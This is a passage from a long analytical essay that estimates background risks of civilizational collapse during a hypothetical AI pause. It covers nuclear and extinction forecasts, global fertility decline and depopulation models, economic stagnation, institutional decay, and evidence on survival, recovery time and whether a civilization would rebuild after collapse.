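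The Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports forecasts of the chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median forecast was 5% among 110 nuclear experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters. Participants thought that six practical policies, including a crisis communications network, would together halve the risk.

In 2026 Alexander gave the same 5% to humanity destroying itself with nuclear weapons during a 30-year pause, but the experts' 5% is for a war that might kill little more than 0.1% of the world's people. The tournament's superforecasters put nuclear extinction by 2050 at 0.01%, 500 times lower than Alexander's figure. Even if his figure includes collapses that humanity survives but never recovers from, he would need to explain why he thinks nuclear war is so much more likely than the superforecasters do, or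 so much more likely to end in extinction or permanent collapse.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement disappears when we compare estimates of the same outcome over the same period. Much remains, and some of what remains probably has little to do with nuclear weapons or pathogens.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, they gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen or usually uses. Experts and superforecasters may be less susceptible, but the tournament did not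 test them this way.

Superforecasters can also be inconsistent. Those in the tournament gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear war would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050, while the other group gave a 1% chance that it would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The first death toll is about 80 times larger, so it ought to be much less likely. Within the tournament, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from each cause other than AI add up to about 0.09%, but subtracting their estimate for AI from their total leaves about 0.6%. Either they were worried about causes that nobody asked about, or they answered broad and narrow questions differently.

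Multiplying several uncertain probabilities gives an estimate that is more uncertain than any of them. To estimate the risk from an engineered pathogen, a forecaster might multiply the chances that someone makes it, that they release it, that it gets past the defences against it, and that it then kills nearly everyone. If each of the four could be three times too high, the product could be 81 times too high. Forecasters who use the same steps can therefore reach very different results even when each assumption looks reasonable.

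The median forecast of the tournament's experts may also not represent the views of their fields, although that doesn't make it wrong. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to study it.

Debate and experience have not settled the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for good arguments, barely changed either side's forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute) found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Their records so far give no reason to prefer one group's forecasts for the century, and accuracy about the next few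 years may not carry over to events that have never happened.

### From catastrophes to a rate of collapse

Converted to yearly rates, the historical and judgement-based figures are closer than the individual forecasts might suggest:

| Basis | What it measures | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's catalogue | Death of at least 10% of humanity within a decade | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, without AI | Death of more than 10% within five years | 0.09% |
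| AI experts in 2026, without AI | Death of more than 10% within five years | 0.07% |
| Ord, without AI | Permanent loss | 0.07% |

Ord's estimate is the outlier, even though his rate is one of the lowest, because he gives permanent loss about the same probability that the AI experts give to losing a tenth of humanity. His rate can be used directly as m, while the others must first be multiplied by the chance that such a catastrophe causes a global collapse and by L, the fraction of the future's value that a collapse destroys.

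Nobody knows the first of these. If between a quarter and all of the catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity led to global collapse, the first three rows would imply that c is between about 0.02% and 0.2% a year, or 2% to 18% a century. A new class of weapon that spread to many people could raise c, and AI systems already in use might help that happen.

Alexander's estimate of 50% a century, or 0.69% a year, is more than three times the top of this range. It could be right only if much of the danger came from decline without any sudden disaster.

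## Estimating the risk of slow decline

Lists of sudden disasters leave out slow decline. Falling fertility is the easiest part of slow decline to measure, and some arguments about innovation and culture depend on it.

### World fertility and population

The total fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have if birth rates at each age stayed as they are now. Without migration, a population eventually shrinks if this rate stays below replacement level, which is about 2.1 in countries where few children die. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the UN estimates the world's rate at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1.

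*World Population Prospects 2024* (UN Population Division, 2024) projects that the world population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the decline is further along. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity is probably already below replacement. They separated a worldwide trend from the trends specific to each of 236 countries, and found that 219 of the country trends were negative and none was levelling off. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they put replacement for the whole world nearer 2.20 children per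 woman, because more children die in poor countries, and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

Nobody can be sure that world fertility has fallen below replacement level. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists three current estimates, from 2.2 to 2.29 children per woman, and notes that many countries register births incompletely. For a decision about pausing AI, the exact year fertility drops below replacement matters less than how far it falls and how long it stays low.

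### Shrinking at 1.5 children per woman

In *Depopulation and Longtermism*, Geruso and Spears (2025) argue that people who care about the distant future should treat depopulation as a serious risk. About 120 billion people have been born so far. They calculate that fewer than 30 billion more would ever be born if the whole world settled at the current fertility rate of the United States. They worry that a few centuries of decline could leave too few people to sustain a complex economy or survive a disaster, though they don't predict that the decline would continue down to the last couple.

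A rough calculation shows the speed. Suppose fertility settles at 1.5 children per woman, about Europe's level, and replacement is 2.05, the figure for a world with little child mortality. Each generation is then 1.5/2.05, or 73%, as large as its parents' generation. If women have their children at 30 on average, the population changes each year by

ln(1.5 / 2.05) / 30 ≈ −0.0104

or about −1%. At that rate it halves every 67 years. A century of decline leaves 35% of the starting population, and three centuries leave 4.4%, which would reduce 10 billion people to 440 million.

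The actual decline would start later, because the large generations already alive still have children to raise and decades to live. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears 2023), an earlier draft of the chapter, follows the UN's projection to 2100 and then assumes that every country moves gradually to the same fertility rate. At 1.5 children per woman, births fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 to below 20 million in 2275 and below 10 million in 2345. The last two dates are 70 years apart, which is close to the 67 years in the rough calculation.

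They use 10 million births a year as an admittedly arbitrary sign that technological complexity might be at risk. The world would still have many people at that point. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) assumes that life expectancy eventually reaches 100, and projects that a world with even lower fertility, 1.4, would still have a billion people in 2370. That is about as many as were alive in the early 1800s, when industrialization was under way, though far more people would be old in 2370.

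In the same projections, the population stabilises at about 8 billion if fertility starts returning to replacement in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if the return starts in 2175. The world had 2 billion people in the late 1920s and 4 billion in the mid-1970s, and science advanced quickly in both periods, so even the later recovery would be hard to call a permanent loss.

### Whether birth rates will recover

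Geruso and Spears looked for recoveries in fertility in 27 countries with reliable records of how many children women had over their lives. In each country, the average for women born in 1950 or later had at some point fallen below 1.9, and it had not risen above 2 again in any of them. They also cite a statistical forecast that gives world fertility a 90% chance of staying below replacement until 2300.

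Yearly birth rates have sometimes recovered, but usually only briefly. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examines 55 low-fertility populations. In 40 of them, fertility rose by at least 0.2 children per woman from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5. Much of the rise came from changes in when women had children. When women postpone having children, the yearly rate drops, and it rises again once the postponement slows, even if women don't have more children over their lifetimes.

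Government payments can also make annual fertility figures misleading. Geruso and Spears (2026) conclude in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that such policies can change these figures a lot while having little effect on the number of children women have over their lifetimes. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year. Its fertility rate was 0.87 in 2025, a record low.

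In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf objects that Geruso and Spears dismiss the possibility that later generations will want different things. Geruso and Spears do allow for a reversal, but the record of 27 failures is weaker evidence against one than it seems. The countries went through many of the same economic and cultural changes, so they are not 27 independent trials. Researchers can't count all of a woman's children until she reaches her forties, so the record covers births to roughly one generation. It also begins too late to include the baby boom. In the United States, the total fertility rate rose from a little over 2 in the 1930s to more than 3.5 in the late 1950s, which few people had expected. The boom faded within 20 years, but it shows that norms about family size can change quickly in either direction.

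A second route to recovery is the growth of groups that have many children. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number has doubled roughly every 20 years. At that pace, there would be 8 billion Amish in a little under 300 years. Geruso and Spears doubt that any group could keep this up. High-fertility groups used to average six children per woman and now often average 2.5, and some of the children leave the group. Geruso and Spears cite simulations in which a small, very fertile group took about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population.

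These doubts are reasonable for the next century or two. Over longer periods the argument is harder to dismiss, because a single group would be enough to reverse population decline if its birth rate stayed high and its children stayed in the group. The result might be a large population with little interest in advanced technology, and whether that counts as recovery depends on what its descendants do.

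### How a shrinking population could end growth

A smaller population could still live comfortably if technology kept improving, but the economist Charles Jones argues in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that it might not. In his model, new ideas come from people, and everyone can benefit from an idea without using it up. A larger population therefore discovers more, and each person benefits from all of those discoveries.

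In a simple version of the argument, A is the stock of useful ideas, N is the population and a is a constant that measures how productive people are at research. Ideas grow at the rate

A′/A = aN

If the population is constant, growth continues forever. If the population shrinks by a proportion d each year, so does the growth rate. Call today's growth rate g. Adding up all future growth gives g/d, so the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling:

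A_final = A_today × e^(g/d)

With growth of 1% a year and the 1.04% shrinkage from the fertility example, technology ends up about 2.6 times as productive as today's and then stops improving.

The ceiling is lower if ideas become harder to find as people discover the easy ones. Economists often allow for this by dividing the growth rate by A^b, where a larger b means that research gets harder faster. The ceiling is then

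A_final = A_today × (1 + bg/d)^(1/b)

If b is 3, technology ends up only about 57% more productive than today's.

Both versions of Jones's model end in stagnation. Living standards level off while the population vanishes, but nobody becomes poorer than people are now. Geruso and Spears point out that the model omits the work of keeping knowledge usable. A society with fewer specialists might lose skills that nobody has time to learn, as Britain lost the potter's wheel after the Romans left. Cheap storage and search could make such losses rarer, but written instructions do not fully replace people who have done the work.

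Recruiting more talented people into research could also delay the ceiling. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, from For Our Posterity, describes work by Jones suggesting that many talented women, and many talented people in China and India, have not become researchers. AI might also assist researchers or replace them. A pause on more capable AI would give up some of this help, though scientists could keep using the systems they already have.

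Economists also disagree about whether low fertility does harm. Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2025), in *The Debate over Falling Fertility*, think its effect on human progress is ambiguous, and Marois and Lutz (2026) argue that *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*. Better education and longer working lives could make up for smaller generations for some time, but not forever, because a person can study or work for only so many years, while an exponential decline keeps making generations smaller.

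### Stagnation in a dangerous period

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a different reason to fear stagnation. He worries that progress could stop at a level of technology that is dangerous or unsustainable. If it had stopped in the 1920s, people would have had no good alternative to fossil fuels as the climate warmed and the fuel ran out. If it stopped soon, people might know how to engineer a deadly pathogen but not how to protect everyone from one.

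At a background risk of 0.1% a year, 300 years of stagnation would carry a 26% chance of permanent loss, even if the stagnation itself harmed nobody. Geruso and Spears add that a small population would find some protection harder to afford, since deflecting an asteroid, for example, costs the same however many people are at risk. If incomes per person were equal, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people would raise twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million.

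MacAskill's argument is strong against stopping progress permanently, but much weaker against a temporary pause. The background risk m already includes the risk from the extra years that such a pause adds, so adding a separate term for stagnation would count that risk twice.

### Cultural drift and weaker institutions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks low fertility is the clearest example of a broader problem, which is that values can drift in directions that make a society less able to sustain itself. Quillette's *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) sets out his argument, which compares cultures to evolving species. For most of history, people lived in many small, distinct cultures. War, famine and disease destroyed the cultures whose customs served them badly, and the survivors' customs spread. Hanson thinks this process has nearly stopped, because trade, travel and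 mass media have merged thousands of cultures into a few large ones, and peace and wealth allow harmful customs to last. Meanwhile, activists and fashions change values faster than before.

Hanson expects innovation to fade as the population shrinks, and insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to grow until they replace the mainstream. He cites the growth of Christianity inside the Roman Empire as a precedent. So even his pessimistic forecast ends with a different civilization growing, though perhaps after centuries of lost progress.

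Hanson's theory explains why nobody should assume that cultural change is good for survival, but it is much less useful for estimating how often cultural drift leads to ruin. For that, he would need a way to tell harmful drift from harmless change before the results are known, and a list of past cultures that drifted to ruin. Cultures also still vary a good deal, with fertility rates from about 0.8 in South Korea to around 6 in parts of Africa. And people can notice a harmful custom and change it on purpose, which species can't do.

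The V-Dem Institute tracks political institutions by asking thousands of experts to rate countries' elections, courts and freedoms. Its *Democracy Report 2025* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. About 72% of people lived in autocracies, the highest share since 1978.

In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned the size of this decline. They looked at facts that don't depend on experts' opinions, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of worldwide backsliding over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have begun rating countries more pessimistically. Their measures could miss subtler damage, such as pressure on judges or newspapers, so both findings may be partly right.

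Democracy has also retreated before. Many democracies fell between the world wars, and others fell in the 1960s and early 1970s, but more countries became democratic after each retreat. An autocracy can still run power stations and laboratories, as China's government does. Loss of freedom is permanent only if it is worldwide and no later generation can undo it.

### Whether Venezuela is a warning for the world

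Venezuela shows how fast institutions can fail in a fairly rich country at peace. It was once among the richest countries in Latin America and held competitive elections for four decades. Between 2013 and 2021 its economy shrank by about three-quarters, and nearly 8 million people have left. Price controls, expropriation, dependence on oil and reckless money-printing caused much of the decline, and American sanctions later deepened it.

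Venezuela's failure is little evidence of how often countries fail in peacetime, because people chose the example knowing that it had failed. A fair count would include all of the roughly 200 countries that might have failed. If five of them had suffered comparable peacetime failures in the past 50 years, the rate would be 5 in 10,000 country-years, or about 5% a century for each country. The number five is only an illustration, but it would have to be more than ten times higher for a typical country to have an even chance of such a failure within a century.

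A worldwide decline like Venezuela's would also require most governments to make ruinous choices at about the same time. Venezuela's neighbours did not copy its policies, and other governments could see the results. But millions of Venezuelans escaped to countries that still functioned, which would be impossible if the whole world failed.

Countries can also recover from very bad government. China lost tens of millions of people to famine between 1959 and 1961, then suspended its university entrance exams for a decade during the Cultural Revolution. After 1978 its economy had one of the fastest periods of growth in history, though it was helped by foreign trade and technology that a worldwide failure would cut off.

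### How much warning people would have

Most empires have declined over decades or centuries. The Ottoman Empire lost territory for more than 200 years before it ended, but the Soviet Union went from superpower to dissolution in a few years. The mass extinctions in the fossil record mostly took tens of thousands of years or longer. Single species can disappear much faster; for example, hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow within 30 years of Europeans discovering it. Fossils are too sparse to reveal a decline that lasted only decades.

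This pattern should not reassure us about nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, which can kill far faster than anything that threatened Rome. But we have a better reason than precedent to expect depopulation to be slow. People have to grow up before they can have children, so even a sharp fall in births takes decades to shrink the workforce.

A slow decline gives people time to respond, but this helps only if they use it. Geruso and Spears compare today's understanding of depopulation to climate science 50 years ago, and stress that no government has a proven remedy. People may also arrange their housing, careers and expectations around small families, which would make larger ones harder to choose. Jones finds that if a society delays the right policies for too long, even the best available path can end in stagnation.

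### What slow decline adds during a pause

Estimates of the chance of permanent loss from slow decline have to rest on judgement, because the historical record doesn't measure it. If slow decline had a 20% chance of ruining civilization within 300 years without advanced AI, and 50% of those declines were permanent, the chance of permanent loss would be 10%. Both assumptions are invented, and the 50% seems pessimistic because many countries, religious groups and later generations would have a chance to reverse the decline.

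The timing of the risk matters as much as its total. The table compares a risk spread evenly over the 300 years with one that starts at zero and rises steadily. In the rising case, the risk during a pause of T years is 1 − 0.9^((T/300)²). The last column uses Alexander's 2026 estimate of a 5% chance of social decline "into oblivion" over 30 years, and assumes that the risk is spread evenly and that any such decline would be permanent.

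| Length of pause | 10% over 300 years, spread evenly | 10% over 300 years, rising from zero | Alexander's 5% over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.035% | 0.0001% | 0.17% |
| 10 years | 0.35% | 0.012% | 1.7% |
| 50 years | 1.7% | 0.29% | 8.2% |

The rising version fits depopulation and stagnation much better. A 50-year pause starting now would end in 2076. If the population peaked at 9 billion in 2056 and then fell by 1% a year, about 7.4 billion people would be alive when the pause ended, about as many as in 2015. Political decay could come sooner, so the true pattern may lie between the two versions.

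Over 50 years, the rising version averages about 0.006% a year, less than a tenth of the 0.07% a year implied by Ord's estimates for causes other than AI. The even version would increase Ord's figure by about half. Slow decline is therefore a minor part of background risk for a pause of ten years or less, unless institutions are much closer to failure than the evidence suggests. In an indefinite pause, it could become one of the largest parts, because the pause would include the later, more dangerous centuries.

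Slow decline is also unlikely to account for the rest of the risk in Alexander's 2023 forecast. If sudden catastrophes have an 18% chance of ruining civilization in a century, the top of the range from the disaster record, slow decline would need about a 39% chance of doing so in the same century to bring the total to 50%. On the early-peak path, the world would still have about 4.5 billion people in 2126, as many as in 1980. Low fertility could make that world older and less inventive, but for the chance of ruin to reach 39%, institutions would have to be likely to fail across most of the world within a few generations.

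## Estimating the chance and speed of recovery

The long-term damage from a global collapse depends on q, the chance of recovery, and v, the prospects of a recovered civilization compared with one that had never collapsed. The chance of recovery depends on whether anyone would survive and whether their descendants would rebuild industry and science. Researchers have studied survival in some detail, rebuilding much less, and v hardly at all.

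### Survival after a collapse

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has also modelled the effects of nuclear war, examined survival in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. By collapse she means that nearly all of the world's industrial food, water and power systems, along with transport, communications and effective government, fail together for more than six months. She asked whether extinction would follow within about a generation in three cases:

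| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, a worse nuclear winter and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, she doubts civilization would collapse at all, because four billion people could probably keep critical systems running in some regions. If it did collapse, she expects violent conflict over supplies, followed by a "grace period" of one to ten years in which the survivors could live on stored goods while they learned to farm, hunt and fish. Supplies would last longer if there were fewer survivors. For 800,000 people, there would be enough of even the scarcest goods for at least 50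 years, so the goods would spoil before they ran out.

Learning to live off the land can be hard. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit communities were thriving, because they did not know how the Inuit hunted. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million people would still know how to feed themselves.

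Repopulating the world would also take few people. Rodriguez estimates 100 to 1,000, and notes that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people die, which would leave 80,000 to 8,000 alive.

Survivors would also benefit from being scattered, since a drought that kills one group may never reach the next. Rodriguez shows how much this could matter by treating each group's fate as independent. Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is

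0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same 99% risk, the chance of extinction would be 45%. Rodriguez considers 99% too pessimistic for groups that large. At 90%, the highest risk she would accept, the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

These low figures depend on independence, and some dangers would threaten every group at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole planet becomes so hostile that each of the 800 groups has a 99.99% chance of dying out. Otherwise, each group's risk is 98.89%. The average risk for a group is still 99%, but the chance of extinction is now

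0.1 × 0.9999^800 + 0.9 × 0.9889^800 ≈ 0.092

or about 1 in 11. That is almost 300 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the hostile planet, where having 800 groups hardly helps. Rodriguez accepts that her calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. She thinks the links would be weak, because survivors would be far apart and would differ in their skills, resources and surroundings.

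Hunger after a nuclear war is one way collapse could lead to extinction. Commenting on Ladish's *Update on civilizational collapse research* (2020), David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after disasters, wrote that stored food might keep about 10% of humanity alive through a nuclear winter that destroyed all farming, if those people could protect it perfectly. If everyone shared food equally instead, a 70% cut in the supply might starve them all. He expects an outcome between these extremes. Nobody could enforce equal sharing worldwide, and unequal access to food, though cruel, would make complete extinction less likely.

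A threat that attacked both people and their food would be harder to escape. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a 2024 warning by leading biologists about "mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life. The biologists thought such bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants, and resist the organisms that eat ordinary bacteria. Distance and variety would protect scattered groups much less against mirror bacteria than against a drought. ÓhÉigeartaigh largely agrees with Rodriguez about more familiar dangers. Nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave people much less able to deal with other threats.

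### How long rebuilding might take

The longest record of recovery comes from prehistory. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used radiocarbon dates as a rough index of population in 16 regions over the past 30,000 years. It found 154 downturns, periods when the index fell clearly below the expected growth trend. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and only 29 lasted more than 500.

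Most downturns ended without a full recovery. In 86% of cases, the index was still lower at the end than at the start, often because another downturn had interrupted the rebound. The index also tracks population, not skills, so a region could return to its trend without regaining all its earlier knowledge.

Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in later ones and recovered from them better. Jehn takes this as a reason to expect a slower recovery today, because modern societies have little practice at recovering. However, the study's measure of frequency divides by the length of each downturn, which gives short downturns high scores. Part of the pattern may therefore arise because short downturns tend to be mild.

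Rebuilding complex societies takes longer than replacing lost people. In *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution*, Wand and Hoyer (2022) used the Seshat databank to track social complexity, scored from features such as population, layers of administration, writing and money. They aligned 23 regions by when each passed a threshold between low and high complexity. The combined data followed an S-shaped curve whose steep section lasted about 2,500 years, or 4,000 with looser definitions of its start and end.

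Around the threshold, the average region had only about 500 years of unbroken political institutions, so complexity kept growing over the long run even though governments repeatedly fell. Some regions acquired more complex institutions from their conquerors, but after a global collapse there might be no neighbour with such institutions.

The figure of 2,500 years also describes only the regions that succeeded. Wand and Hoyer left out 12 of Seshat's 35 regions, including all those in Australia and Oceania, because they never passed the threshold. So we can't assume that every society would recover within 2,500 years, though we also can't conclude that a third would fail to recover, because colonisation and the end of the dataset cut some of the excluded regions' histories short.

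Jehn uses evidence of this kind to estimate that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to reach the complexity of a pre-industrial state and 500 to industrialise. He assumes favourable conditions throughout, such as a stable, warm climate. He thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely if the collapse has not ruined the environment, but is much less sure about what would follow.

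Jeffrey Ladish, who spent a few months researching collapse in 2019, expected complete recovery within decades or a couple of centuries in most cases. He and Jehn disagree less than their numbers suggest, because they start from very different losses:

| Where survivors start | What they still have to do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Some working states and much surviving technology | Repair and replace | Decades to 200 years (Ladish) |
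| Pre-industrial states | Industrialise | 500 years (Jehn) |
| Simple farming societies | Build complex states, then industrialise | 3,000 years (Jehn) |
| Hunter-gatherers everywhere | Establish farming, build states and industrialise | 5,000 years (Jehn) |

Ladish thinks government planning matters as much as population, and cites the recoveries of Germany and Japan after the Second World War. A commenter on his essay replied that Germany had lost only about 10% of its people and Japan 5%. Both countries also traded with an undamaged United States, which gave them aid. These examples suggest that recovery could be quick if some large countries escape the collapse, but they are little evidence of what would happen if none do.

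Even so, Jehn's 5,000 years is probably too long for most collapses. Survivors would start as hunter-gatherers only if farming were lost on every continent, and Rodriguez expects many survivors to keep farming or relearn it even after 99.99% of people have died.

Even a recovery that took several thousand years would not by itself destroy humanity's long-term future, though it would be a disaster for everyone now alive and for many generations after them. If the risk of natural extinction is 1 in 870,000 a year, the lower of the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived, waiting 5,000 years adds a risk of about 0.6%. At their more cautious limit of 1 in 87,000, it adds 5.6%.

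### Whether industry would start a second time

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill is optimistic about rebuilding. The video channel A Happier World, summarising his chapter on collapse, describes a worst case in which 99% of people die. That would leave 80 million people, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have tools, machines, buildings and libraries. Some would probably be engineers, chemists or farmers.

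Two of the historical examples in the summary, the Black Death and Hiroshima, suggest that people can rebuild after huge losses, but the survivors did not have to reinvent industry in either case. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover from the Black Death, but the plague left the continent's technology intact. The atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings. The city had the rest of Japan to supply it, and within days a limited rail service was running and the water pumps worked again. The population returned to its earlier level within about a decade.

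MacAskill worries more about fuel than about any other obstacle to recovery. Britain industrialised with easily reached coal, and people have burned much of the world's most accessible supply. He expects survivors to need fossil fuels before they could make modern solar panels or wind turbines, so he sees preserving shallow coal as an extra reason to stop burning it now.

Wood could replace some of the coal. Brazilian ironmakers still smelt iron with charcoal on a large scale. The economic historian Tony Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal England used around 1850 would have taken about 48 million acres of woodland, which is one and a half times the country's area and roughly 3 acres per person. At that rate, 80 million survivors would need about 230 million acres, or about 2% of today's forest. A depopulated world would therefore have enough wood in total, but transporting it would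 be difficult because wood grows thinly over large areas, whereas a single mine can supply a city for decades. Survivors might have to build their industry beside rivers, which could carry the timber and turn waterwheels.

Metals are a smaller problem, because people have moved vast amounts of them from deep mines into cities. Survivors could take copper from wiring and steel from buildings, and melting down scrap aluminium takes only about 5% of the energy needed to make it from ore. But much of the iron would rust within a few centuries, so less usable scrap would remain if recovery came late.

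Survivors would also know, or could read, what had worked before. Many inventions came late because nobody had thought of them, rather than because they were hard to make. Jehn gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built long before they did. People who knew that germs cause disease, or that a magnet moving past a wire produces electricity, could skip centuries of false starts. However, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) points out that distant descendants might not know an archive existed or be able to interpret it. It suggests that planners study how to communicate across many generations.

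A deeper worry is that the industrial revolution may have been lucky. Farming and states arose independently in several parts of the world, but industry began only once, in Britain. This is weaker evidence of luck than it seems, because British methods spread too quickly for any other region to industrialise independently. We can't tell whether a second independent industrial revolution would have come 100 years later or 10,000.

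Even a rare event becomes likely over a long enough time. If pre-industrial societies had a 20% chance of industrialising in each millennium, their chance of doing so within 10,000 years would be 89%. With a 5% chance per millennium, the chance would be 40% within 10,000 years and 92% within 50,000. These rates are invented, but they show that bad luck alone would rarely make a collapse permanent. A permanent collapse would require an obstacle that lasted for tens of thousands of years, such as ruined soils, a lack of usable fuel or a culture that reliably suppressed invention.

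### Why population might not rebound

Many arguments for recovery assume that the survivors would multiply. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, checked this assumption against three standard models of how many children people have. Only the Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population, guarantees a rebound. When many people die, each survivor has more land and a higher income and so can afford more children, and the population grows back to its old limit.

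In another model, social norms determine family size. Survivors keep having as many children as they would have had anyway, so a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been.

The third is the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study modern fertility. In this model, higher incomes make children more affordable, but higher wages also mean that parents give up more pay for the time they spend raising children. With typical values for the model's inputs, the population partly recovers if the disaster kills less than about 13% of people. Above that level, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the original one. The amplification is greatest for disasters that kill about 35%. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on these figures, which they use only to show that amplification is possible.

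They put more weight on a result that does not depend on those values. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all machines and buildings. Each surviving worker has as much equipment as before, so wages stay the same. If people base their decisions about children on their own wages and wealth, they have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population is then permanently 50% lower than it would have been.

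This result holds only if halving both workers and capital exactly halves production, and if machines can substitute for natural resources. Otherwise, survivors would gain from having twice as much land each. The model must also remain accurate into the distant future. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that it ignores the effect of population on the rate of invention. They also accept that limits on resources could return if high-fertility groups came to dominate, or if AI let machines and capital multiply until energy or land ran short. In either case, the loss of population would be temporary.

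The world sustained industry and science with 4 billion people in the mid-1970s, so their finding is also not about whether these would return. A permanently halved population would affect v rather than q. For someone who values the future by the number of good lives in it, v would be 0.5 after such a war, and L would be at least 50% even if every survivor lived in a thriving economy.

Recovery also depends on how severe the collapse is. Economists consider the Malthusian model a poor guide to modern fertility because industry has loosened the limits set by natural resources and fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. A collapse deep enough to end industry would reverse both conditions. Most survivors would farm, their children could help in the fields, and there would be plenty of empty land. A population of 80 million would take about 920 years to reach 8 billion if it grew by 0.5%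 a year, and 4,600 years if it grew by 0.1%.

A collapse that killed most people but left the modern habit of having small families in place could be worse for population. The survivors might keep their schools and electricity while each generation was smaller than the last, as in the gradual depopulation that Geruso and Spears describe. The models are therefore a good reason not to assume that v is close to 1, but a weaker reason to think industry would never return.

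### Recovering more than once

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in the essay collection *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be permanent, though he doesn't rule out either. In a comment on the A Happier World summary, he said the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's. Ladish was very uncertain whether a recovered civilization would handle dangerous technology better or worse than ours. People who remembered a nuclear war might be more careful with nuclear weapons, but that memory could fade over the centuries it took to build new ones.

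A recovered civilization could collapse again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for measuring the chance that humanity eventually reaches lasting safety, however many times it collapses first, rather than the chance of a single recovery. The essay takes lasting safety to mean settling other star systems.

The simplest model in the essay assumes that every industrial civilization faces the same odds. Let s be the chance that it reaches lasting safety, and x the chance that it collapses first. In the remaining cases, humanity is lost without a chance to rebuild. After a collapse, people recover with chance q and face the same odds again. The chance of eventual success, w, is therefore

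w = s + xqw

which gives

w = s / (1 − xq)

If s is 50%, x is 30% and q is 80%, then w is about 66%. A collapse reduces it to 80% of 66%, or 53%, because people first have to recover. In this model, their prospects after recovery are as good as before the collapse, so v is 1 and L is 1 − q, or 20%.

The result changes if each civilization leaves fewer resources for the next. According to the essay, the first civilization to rebuild might still have coal to use but leave too little for its successors, and phosphorus for fertiliser might run out after two or three rebuildings. If only one rebuilding is possible, the rebuilt civilization has a 50% chance of success, while the original has 0.5 + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 62%. The rebuilt civilization's chance is 81% of the original's, so v is 0.81 and L rises from 20% to 35%.

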